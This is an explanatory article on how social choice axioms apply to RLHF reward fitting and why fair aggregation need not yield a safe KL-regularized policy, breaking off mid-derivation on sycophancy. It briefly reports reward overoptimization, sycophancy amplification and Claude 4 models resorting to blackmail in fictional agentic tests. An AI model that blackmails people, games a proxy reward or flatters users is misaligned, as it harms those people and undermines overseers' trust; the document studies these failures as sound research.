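# Why fair aggregation of preferences does not guarantee a safe policy: social choice axioms, reward overoptimization and KL regularization

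## How comparisons become a reward and then a policy

A language model trained only to predict text is not yet a good assistant, so developers train it further in a phase called post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a score, called the reward. Developers then adjust the language model until its responses score higher. The policy is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

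People disagree about which response is better, so a single score has to combine conflicting preferences. Social choice theory studies such combinations mathematically, usually with elections as the example. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's comparisons into one ranking or one reward. An axiom is a property that the rule must have for every set of preferences it may receive. Researchers began applying these axioms to RLHF in earnest around 2024, but it is still unclear how much they guarantee about the resulting policy.

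As of 2026, developers mostly use preference-based rewards for open-ended qualities such as helpfulness and tone. For reasoning models and agents, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the dominant approach rewards results that a program can verify, such as a correct answer or a passed test. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, puts RLHF last of eight stages because a learned reward is easy to game. Some developers have also changed the form of the reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses a reasoning model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with one that grades responses using written rubrics.

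### Comparisons from people who disagree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early assistant. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a set of prompts, then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on those answers. The result served as the reference policy, meaning the model before reward optimization. The team then sampled several responses to each of about 33,000 prompts and had the contractors rank them. A ranking of four responses yields six pairwise comparisons. Most of the responses came from models fine-tuned only on the written answers, and the rest came from models already trained with reward optimization. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences came from a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

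Even a small, trained group disagrees. The labelers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest pairs. Some of this disagreement is plainly noise, since the majority label of three people matched the researchers' own labels 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single person's label. But more votes do not remove all the disagreement. According to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), such questions have no unambiguous right answer, so even labelers who understand the task the same way and try to be consistent often differ.

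If labelers disagree because of noise around a shared standard, they are interchangeable and fitting a reward is statistical estimation, but if they disagree because their values differ, fitting a reward is closer to holding a vote. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argue that alignment often involves the second kind of disagreement, and that this is where axioms become useful. One cannot tell from agreement rates alone which kind a dataset contains.

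### Fitting the reward

Most RLHF pipelines use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden value $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between the two values:

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\eta\,(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

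The left side is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The choice sharpness $\eta$ measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. With $\eta = 1$, a value gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of picking the better response, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. A larger $\eta$ brings both closer to 100%. Under this model, one can estimate only the product of $\eta$ and the gap from comparisons, so one sets $\eta$ to 1 when fitting a reward, and the fitted $r$ includes the factor $\eta$.

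The reward model $r_\theta$ is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Here $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Developers choose $\theta$ to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\Big(1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+)\,-\,r_\theta(x,y^-))}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded comparisons, $y^+$ is the response that the person chose and $y^-$ is the other one. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Two people who vote in opposite directions on the same pair therefore pull the scores in opposite directions, and if a pair splits people evenly, its part of the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. The sum keeps no record of who cast which vote, or of how strongly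 anyone felt.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt does not change the fit, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. When Chang and colleagues scored three public preference datasets with one open reward model, the responses people had chosen averaged 17.06 in one dataset and −4.23 in another. They warn against ranking the datasets by such numbers.

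### Optimizing a policy against the reward

The next step trains a policy $\pi$ to produce responses with high reward while a penalty holds it near the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field, state the objective in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

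$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, first over prompts $x$ from a distribution $D$ and then over the responses $y$ that the policy produces, so the first term inside the brackets is the average reward. The second term contains the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, if a policy never produces responses that make up half of the reference policy's probability mass, and doubles the probability of every other response, its KL divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats.

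A larger optimization strength $\beta$ weakens the penalty and pushes the policy harder towards high reward. Papers define $\beta$ differently. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty, which is $1/\beta$ here.

If the policy may be any distribution at all, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\beta\, r(x,y)}.$$

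The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. We can check the solution by writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$. For a given prompt, the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)\big)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so no other policy does as well as $\pi^*$.

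The formula implies that optimization multiplies the odds of response $y$ against response $y'$ by $e^{\beta(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}$. A reward gap of 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of 1.6 when $\beta = 1$ and by a factor of 148 when $\beta = 10$. Halpern and colleagues point out that an aggregation error that looks minor in the reward can therefore become large in the policy. A response to which the reference policy assigns zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, but a rare response can become common if its reward is high enough.

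Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Developers instead approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization updates the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov and colleagues avoid reinforcement learning by solving the formula above for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss. $Z(x)$ then cancels, so the comparisons can train the policy directly. Their method needs no separate reward model, but the policy still defines an implicit reward, which equals $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

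Best-of-n sampling is a second way to optimize against a reward, and it involves no further training of the language model. One draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, scores them all and outputs the one with the highest score. The number $n$ plays the part of $\beta$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the KL divergence of this procedure from the reference policy as

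$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

That comes to 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples adds only about four nats, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the reference policy even when it uses a lot of compute.

### What the axioms require of the reward

Ge and colleagues apply two axioms from voting theory, treating labelers as voters and responses as candidates. Pareto optimality (PO), which Halpern and colleagues call unanimity, requires that if every voter prefers $a$ to $b$, the learned reward ranks $a$ above $b$. Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) applies when the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, and the reward class (the set of reward functions from which the developers choose) can express it. The learned reward must then give exactly that ranking.

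Suppose three voters rank three responses to one prompt from best to worst. Voters 1 and 2 rank them $a, b, c$, and voter 3 ranks them $b, c, a$.

| Pair | Votes | PO requires | PMC requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 to 1 for $a$ | nothing | $a$ above $b$ |
| $a$ and $c$ | 2 to 1 for $a$ | nothing | $a$ above $c$ |
| $b$ and $c$ | 3 to 0 for $b$ | $b$ above $c$ | $b$ above $c$ |

PO allows three of the six possible rankings, those with $b$ above $c$, while PMC allows only $a, b, c$. PMC requires nothing when majority preferences do not form a ranking. For example, if the three ballots were $a, b, c$ and $b, c, a$ and $c, a, b$, majorities would prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$.

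To see how Bradley–Terry fitting behaves as a voting rule, one needs the Borda score, which goes back to an eighteenth-century election method. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random comparison response:

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D_x}\big[P_x(y \succ y')\big],$$

where $D_x$ is the distribution from which the responses for comparison on prompt $x$ come. Suppose that there are unlimited comparisons and that each response may receive any score, independently of the others. Then the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind this result back to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

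Suppose that, in the example, the comparison response is drawn evenly from the other two, so that each response's score is its average share of the votes against them. Response $a$ wins two thirds of the votes against each rival and scores 2/3. Response $b$ wins one third against $a$ and all of them against $c$, so it also scores 2/3, and $c$ scores 1/6. The fit thus ties $a$ with $b$, although a majority prefers $a$. With three voters of the first type and two of the second, $b$ scores 0.7 and $a$ scores 0.6, although the majority still prefers $a$. The Borda rule favors broadly acceptable responses, and no voter ranks $b$ last. This is why, as Ge and colleagues note, the rule satisfies PO but not PMC. A real reward model has to score all responses with one set of parameters, and under that restriction even PO can fail.

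Labs can also change the aggregation rule without changing the loss. Many first take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the winner, not the margin. Halpern and colleagues observe that the fit then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

PO and PMC both apply after the reward is fitted and before the policy is optimized. Ge and colleagues define them only by how the reward orders the candidates on which people voted. The axioms do not depend on the size of the gaps between scores, although the closed-form solution depends on it exponentially. Neither axiom covers responses outside the ballot. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, regard this as a basic difference from elections, where the candidates are fixed and finite. Labelers see only samples from an effectively infinite space of texts, and the reward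 must score texts that no one has seen. Dai and Fleisig propose a broader version of unanimity that covers unseen responses and unseen voters. This is a much stronger condition, but it still applies only to the reward.

### From the reward to the policy

The fitted reward is a proxy reward, the quantity that training optimizes. The true reward is whatever the designers want to raise. The two can differ because the reward model predicts the labelers' judgments badly, or because those judgments miss something the designers care about. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns about the second problem. If the same pool of labelers supplies the training data and grades the result, good grades show only that the policy has fitted those labelers' judgments. Since the true reward is expensive or impossible to measure, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in its place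 and fitted smaller proxy models to the gold model's labels.

Optimization makes the difference between proxy and true reward matter more. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT used responses from models that had not yet gone through reward optimization, and a policy strongly optimized for high scores drifts away from such responses. It then produces responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, which is called distribution shift. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a main reason for the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. When the penalty is too weak given the reward model's errors, the result can be reward overoptimization, in which further optimization raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or, as Gao and colleagues observed, falls.

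Prompts can shift as well as responses. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that when the company trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the alignment training used ordinary chat-based RLHF data with no tool use. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but not for models acting as agents, some of which resorted to blackmail in fictional test scenarios. Anthropic has since broadened the training.

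Halpern and colleagues write in their survey that a reward model with desirable aggregation properties "need not induce a policy that does the same". In the three-voter example, a reward can satisfy both PO and PMC on $a$, $b$ and $c$ while the policy puts most of its probability on a fourth response that none of the voters saw.

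## Proofs about the aggregation rule and how far they reach

Most theorems on reward aggregation concern why Pareto optimality (PO) can fail when a single set of parameters produces all the scores, and how to restore it.

### When every response has its own score

Take one prompt, unlimited comparisons, and a freely chosen score for each response. The Bradley–Terry loss then becomes an average over pairs of responses from the comparison distribution $D_x$:

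$$\mathcal{L}_x(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D_x}\Big[P_x(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big].$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the scores minimizing this loss follow the Borda order. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which works out to

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_x}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_x}\big[P_x(y\succ z)\big] \;=\; \mathrm{Borda}(y).$$

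The left side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for $y$, and the right side is its win rate in the votes. The left side equals $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$ is strictly increasing and is the same function for every response. So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. It has none if, for example, all voters submit the same ranking, because widening the gaps between scores then always lowers the loss.

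To prove PO, suppose every voter ranks $a$ above $b$. Any voter who ranks $b$ above a third response $z$ also ranks $a$ above $z$, so $a$ does at least as well as $b$ against every other response. It also beats $b$ directly, so its Borda score is higher. PMC fails because the response that a majority prefers can have the lower Borda score, as in the previous section's five-voter example.

This PO guarantee holds for any group of voters with consistent rankings. It covers only the order of the responses that can come up for comparison, one prompt at a time. But Halpern and colleagues draw one consequence for the policy, which is that in the closed-form solution, optimization multiplies a response's probability by a larger factor when its Borda score is higher.

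### How a linear reward can overrule a unanimous vote

A reward model computes a list of numbers, called features, from each response and turns them into a score. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, which they call linear social choice. Each candidate $c$ has a fixed feature vector $\mathbf{x}_c$, and its reward is the inner product $r_\theta(c)=\langle\theta,\mathbf{x}_c\rangle$ with a single parameter vector $\theta$. This matches a reward model in which developers freeze the language model and train only the last layer. Each voter also ranks the candidates by a linear function of the same features, but the learner is given only the rankings.

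The learner picks $\theta$ to minimize

$$\sum_{a\neq b} n_{a\succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big),$$

where $n_{a\succ b}$ is the number of voters who prefer $a$ to $b$ and $\ell$ is a loss function. The choice $\ell(t)=\log(1+e^t)$ gives Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues prove that the resulting rule fails both PO and PMC whenever $\ell$ can fall below $\ell(0)$ and is either nondecreasing and convex, or strictly convex. Hinge loss and exponential loss also meet these conditions, so switching to another standard loss does not help.

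Their counterexample starts with three candidates, $a$ at $(2,1)$, $b$ at $(1,1)$ and $c$ at $(0,0)$. A majority ranks them $a, b, c$ and everyone else ranks them $c, b, a$. Candidate $c$ always scores zero, and a suitable $\theta$ can give $a$ and $b$ any scores, so the linear form does not restrict the fit yet. With the Bradley–Terry loss, the best fit puts $b$ halfway between $c$ and $a$. That requires $\theta_2=0$, and $\theta_1$ must be positive because the majority prefers $a$. The fitted reward therefore increases with the first coordinate and does not depend on the second.

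Now add a near-copy of each candidate. The copies $a'$ and $b'$ lie a small distance $\varepsilon$ to the left of the originals. The copy $c'$ lies $\varepsilon$ to the left of $c$ and $\delta\varepsilon$ above it, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Both groups of voters can prefer $c'$ to $c$. The minority has the parameter vector $(-1,0)$ and likes anything further left. The majority has the vector $(1,k)$ with $k>1/\delta$, so for them the gain in height outweighs the step to the left. (The published proof gives the majority the vector $(1,1)$, which would put $c'$ below $c$. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the proof contains an incorrect vector and that the theorem stands once one corrects it.)

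If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the copies would repeat every comparison between different candidates four times and add a constant to the loss, so the best $\theta$ would not change. By continuity, the best $\theta$ barely changes when $\varepsilon$ is small. The fitted reward still increases to the right, and $c'$ scores below $c$ although every voter prefers $c'$.

The table shows this calculation for two majority voters and one minority voter, with $\delta=1/2$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the majority vector $(1,3)$. The Bradley–Terry fit is $\theta\approx(0.42,\,0.09)$.

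| Candidate | Position | Rank for two voters | Rank for one voter | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $(2,\,1)$ | 1 | 6 | 0.93 |
| $a'$ | $(1.9,\,1)$ | 2 | 5 | 0.89 |
| $b$ | $(1,\,1)$ | 3 | 4 | 0.51 |
| $b'$ | $(0.9,\,1)$ | 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
| $c'$ | $(-0.1,\,0.05)$ | 5 | 1 | −0.04 |
| $c$ | $(0,\,0)$ | 6 | 2 | 0.00 |

All three voters rank $c'$ above $c$, but the fit ranks $c$ above $c'$. PMC also fails, because two of the three voters share a ranking that the vector $(1,3)$ produces, and the fit does not return that ranking.

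*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. When voters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so disputed pairs together limit the length of $\theta$. Comparisons that are common, or whose candidates lie far apart in feature space, then have the most influence on its direction. The candidates $c$ and $c'$ lie so close together that their unanimous comparison has almost no influence. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a single voter is enough for a violation if the length of $\theta$ is fixed outright. They also reduce the original example to four candidates. In two dimensions, three candidates would not be enough for Bradley–Terry with complete data unless they lay on one line, because a linear reward can fit all the score differences between three non-collinear candidates independently.

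The theorem proves that such sets of candidates and voters exist, not how often they occur. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and offer them as a way to compare methods, not as a method that outperforms current RLHF. They assume that every voter ranks every candidate, which strengthens the negative result because the fit fails even with complete data. However, Halpern and colleagues call the linear model an analytically convenient special case, because many developers train the features along with the last layer.

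### Majority verdicts are not enough

One fix is to fit the reward only to the majority's preference on each pair, as many labs already do. Ge and colleagues prove that this guarantees pairwise majority consistency (PMC) for almost any nondecreasing loss. If some $\theta$ produces the majority ranking, multiplying $\theta$ by ever larger numbers pushes the loss towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one majority pair wrong and incurs a loss of at least $\ell(0)$ on that pair.

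PO still fails, and the failure extends well beyond loss minimization. Ge and colleagues show that no rule whose only input is the majority verdicts can satisfy PO if its output has to be a linear reward. Their proof uses nine candidates in four dimensions. Eight of them lie at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction along each axis, and the ninth, $c^*$, lies at $(1/5,1/5,1/5,1/5)$. A majority prefers $c^*$ to each of the others. But no linear reward can rank it first, since

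$$r_\theta(c^*)=\tfrac15\sum_i\theta_i\;\le\;\tfrac15\sum_i|\theta_i|\;<\;\max_i|\theta_i|,$$

and one of the eight axis candidates always scores $\max_i|\theta_i|$. The rule therefore has to put some other candidate above $c^*$. For each candidate it might pick, Ge and colleagues construct five voters who produce exactly the same majority verdicts but who all prefer $c^*$ to that candidate. The majority verdicts do not reveal which group of five is voting, so whatever the rule's output, it overrules a unanimous preference in at least one of these cases.

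This is peculiar to restricted rewards. Copeland's rule uses only majority verdicts, and it satisfies both PO and PMC when every ranking is available.

### A rule that restores both axioms

To satisfy PO, a rule needs information about which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues add this information to Copeland's rule and call the result leximax Copeland subject to PO.

1. For each candidate, count how many others it beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
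2. List every pair on which all voters agree, and from then on allow only rankings that respect the whole list.
3. To fill first place, go through the candidates from the highest Copeland score down. For each one, check whether some $\theta$ ranks it first while respecting the unanimous pairs. The first candidate to pass takes the place.
4. Keep that place fixed and fill the second in the same way, then the third, until no candidates remain.

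Each check is a linear program for finding a $\theta$ that satisfies $r_\theta(a)\ge r_\theta(b)+1$ for every pair whose order is already settled. The number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of candidates. In the table above, the Copeland scores of $a, a', b, b', c', c$ are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The vector $(1,3)$ produces that ranking, so the rule returns that ranking, which places $c'$ above $c$.

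The rule satisfies PO by construction, as long as at least one ranking passes the test in step 2. In this model, each voter's own ranking passes, because it is linear and respects every unanimous pair. The rule also satisfies PMC. If the majority verdicts form a ranking, its top candidate beats all the others, the next beats all but one, and so on, so it is the same as the Copeland ranking. It also respects every unanimous pair, so the rule returns it if a linear reward can produce it. Ge and colleagues also prove that a candidate ranked first by a majority comes first, and that moving the winner up in someone's ranking never removes it from first place. The rule fails separability, which requires that if it gives two groups of voters the same ranking separately, it also gives that ranking when the groups are combined.

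The rule requires only the majority's preference between each pair of candidates and a list of the pairs on which everyone agrees, not a complete ranking from each person. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majority preferences and the unanimous pairs from samples. The rule's guarantees cover only the candidates people voted on.

### Richer rewards and better-balanced comparisons

A linear function of frozen features is a crude reward model, so one might expect a more flexible one to avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that flexibility alone does not. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, Bradley–Terry and similar losses still fail both PO and PMC, even with two features and three voters. (The loss must be strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero.)

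The construction follows the same idea as the linear one. It begins with two candidates at the same point and places the rest so that $-x-y$ is the only polynomial of the permitted degree that reproduces the best possible scores exactly. Hollender and Kraiczy then move one of the two candidates slightly up and to the right, which every voter prefers. The fitted polynomial stays close to $-x-y$, which falls in that direction, so the preferred candidate scores lower. For degree $d$, the construction uses $d(d+1)+2$ candidates, or 4 for linear rewards, 8 for quadratics and 112 for degree 10. Flexibility does help with a fixed set of candidates, since a reward model that can score them all independently reduces to the Borda case, but for any fixed degree there is a larger set on which the fit fails.

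They prove a similar result, for PO only, for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, ReLU activation and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that PO also fails for deeper networks and for transformers of fixed architecture.

Their positive result changes the data and keeps the linear reward. A comparison between $a$ and $b$ has a difference vector, $\mathbf{x}_b-\mathbf{x}_a$. For a linear voter, the direction of this vector settles which candidate is better, while its length affects only how strongly the comparison pulls on the loss. This allows a wider definition of PO that does not depend on a list of candidates. If voters have parameter vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, then $\theta$ satisfies PO over the whole feature space when, for every direction $x$,

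$$\langle v_i,x\rangle>0\ \text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \langle\theta,x\rangle>0.$$

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the best linear fit satisfies this wider condition, for Bradley–Terry and many other convex losses, if comparisons cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and at least two voters differ. With such symmetric data, turning $\theta$ towards a voter's vector, without changing its length, always lowers that voter's part of the loss. If the fitted $\theta$ got some unanimous direction wrong, one could turn it closer to every voter's vector at once. The total loss would fall, so $\theta$ could not have been the best fit.

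Both symmetry conditions matter. If comparisons are longer in some directions than in others, PO can fail for Bradley–Terry even when the directions are uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy used GPT-6 to complete the proof of this counterexample. Developers could fix unequal lengths by rescaling each difference vector before computing the loss. Unequal coverage of directions is harder to fix because it may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the setting as idealized, and they leave open how many comparisons a finite dataset would need.

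PMC still fails with uniform data, though Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable there. If a share $p$ of voters has one parameter vector and the rest have another, PMC makes the reward jump from the second vector to the first as $p$ passes one half. A compromise between the two would be more sensible in many applications.

Of the PO guarantees here, only this one covers responses that nobody compared. It assumes that each voter's preferences follow a single linear function across all responses, so the extension to unseen responses depends on the model of the voters as much as on the fitting method. Hollender and Kraiczy think that linearity and unanimity are both more realistic when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, than when they are many people, who will rarely all agree. Halpern and colleagues instead defend PO as a minimum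 standard, because a reward that violates it fails to reflect the strongest consensus that votes can express.

### Whether any linear reward can satisfy the axioms

Leximax Copeland relies on Ge and colleagues' assumption that every voter's ranking is itself linear. Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption. Their simplest example has three candidates at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward can only increase or decrease along the line, so it produces just two of the six possible rankings. If every voter puts the middle candidate first, no linear reward satisfies PO, and leximax Copeland returns nothing because no candidate passes the check for first place.

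Nasipuri and colleagues give an exact test for when this happens. Each pair that the axioms require the reward to order gives a difference vector from the worse candidate to the better one. A linear reward can satisfy all the requirements if and only if no combination of these vectors with nonnegative weights, not all zero, adds up to zero. In the example, the middle candidate must beat both neighbors, so the difference vectors are $1-0=1$ and $1-2=-1$. These add up to zero, so no $\theta$ works.

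With $d$ features and at most $d+1$ candidates in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), a linear reward can produce any ranking. Real datasets usually contain far more candidates than features. For these datasets, Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction $s_c$ to each candidate's reward, so that $r(c)=\langle\theta,\mathbf{x}_c\rangle+s_c$, and find the smallest total correction that makes the axioms hold by a chosen margin. Such corrections exist for any set of voter rankings. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones.

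The corrections exist only for candidates in the dataset, though, so for new responses developers would have to deploy the linear part alone, which has no guarantee. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second program that also penalizes the linear part for each pair it gets wrong.

They tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a deliberation experiment in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 of these small elections, with 768 features per statement. An ordinary linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the other majority pairs, while the linear part of their own reward reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would reverse no unanimous pairs, so the 2.2% is the relevant figure for Ge and colleagues' theorem. Some majority reversals would occur even under the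 Borda order. These figures measure how well each reward agrees with the recorded votes, not how it would rank new statements.

### Finer features and near-duplicate responses

The work discussed so far takes the features as given, but developers also choose or train them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies the effect of making the features more detailed. Two responses with identical features must receive the same score, so coarse features hide some disagreements among voters that finer features would expose.

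They illustrate this with three responses in a cycle. Two thirds of the votes favor $y_1$ over $y_2$, two thirds favor $y_2$ over $y_3$, and two thirds favor $y_3$ over $y_1$. If the features do not distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$, the reward must score them equally and misses the preference between them. If the features distinguish all three, the reward still cannot fit the votes, because matching each win rate would require the three score gaps around the cycle to add up to $3\log 2$, and they always add up to zero.

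Dong and colleagues compare the reward's average loss with that of an ideal predictor that knows every win rate. They prove that the difference always equals the sum of two terms. Embedding loss is the information that the features discard, and agreement cost is the misfit that remains because one score per response cannot reproduce the votes. In the three-response example, the difference is about 0.057 nats per pair with either set of features, but it is all embedding loss with the coarse features and all agreement cost with the fine ones.

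As features become more detailed, a lower bound on embedding loss falls and a lower bound on agreement cost rises. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi rankings and synthetic data, the total was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail. Training the features together with the reward does not reliably find that level. Dong and colleagues model repeated rounds in which the current reward reweights the responses by $e^{\beta r}$ before the next fit, and neither the embedding loss nor the agreement cost is guaranteed to shrink. Their measure, unlike PO and PMC, depends on the size of the score gaps. But its target is the average vote over a given distribution of responses, so a low loss means only that the reward predicts votes well on that distribution.

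The choice of responses for comparison can also distort the reward. Suppose four voters rank three responses $a, b, c$ and one ranks them $b, c, a$. The Borda scores are 0.8 for $a$ and 0.6 for $b$. If the dataset contains four near-identical versions of $c$ instead of one, $b$ rises to 0.84 and overtakes $a$, although no voter's preferences have changed. Language models readily produce such paraphrases. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount. This is stricter than the usual voting axiom because it protects the whole reward function, not just the winner. Standard Bradley–Terry fitting does not satisfy it. According to Halpern and colleagues, a weighted version does if win rates change smoothly between similar responses. Each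 response's weight is the share of the response space that lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies divide one weight among them. The guarantee depends on how people choose to measure similarity between texts.

### What the theorems leave out

PO and PMC depend only on the order of the scores, so $10\,\theta$ satisfies them whenever $\theta$ does. In the closed-form policy, however, multiplying $\theta$ by ten has the same effect as making $\beta$ ten times larger. Clone robustness limits how much the scores move when someone adds a near-duplicate, but it does not determine how large the gaps between scores should be.

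All these results also measure success by the raters' votes. If every rater prefers a fluent false answer to a true one, PO requires the reward to rank the false answer higher. Under Hollender and Kraiczy's conditions, the fitted reward would extend that shared mistake to comparisons that no rater made.

The proofs barely involve the reference policy or optimization strength. Both appear in Halpern and colleagues' remark about the closed-form policy, and $\beta$ appears again in Dong and colleagues' model of repeated training. None of the theorems limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, or how much probability it gives to a response that people would reject if they saw it.

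## How a correct ranking can still lead to a harmful policy

A reward improves the policy if it correctly ranks every response the policy can produce. Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) guarantee much less than a correct ranking of all those responses.

### What a correct ranking guarantees

For a single prompt, the closed-form policy $\pi_\beta$ at optimization strength $\beta$ multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and divides by $Z(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\beta r(y)}]$.

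Suppose the true reward $r_{\text{true}}$ never decreases as the proxy reward $r$ rises. That is, for all responses $y$ and $y'$ with positive probability under the reference policy, if $r(y)>r(y')$, then $r_{\text{true}}(y)\ge r_{\text{true}}(y')$. Then the expected true reward never falls as $\beta$ grows.

To see why, let $g(y)$ be any bounded property of a response, such as its true reward, or a 1 if it contains a false claim and a 0 if it does not. The average of $g$ under the optimized policy is

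$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,e^{\beta r}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{\beta r}]}.$$

Differentiating this ratio with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g\,r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g,r).$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) state this formula as a lemma in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. It means that a little more optimization raises the average of $g$ if the policy's current responses with high proxy reward also tend to have high $g$.

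The sign of the covariance is easiest to see with two independent draws $y$ and $y'$ from $\pi_\beta$:

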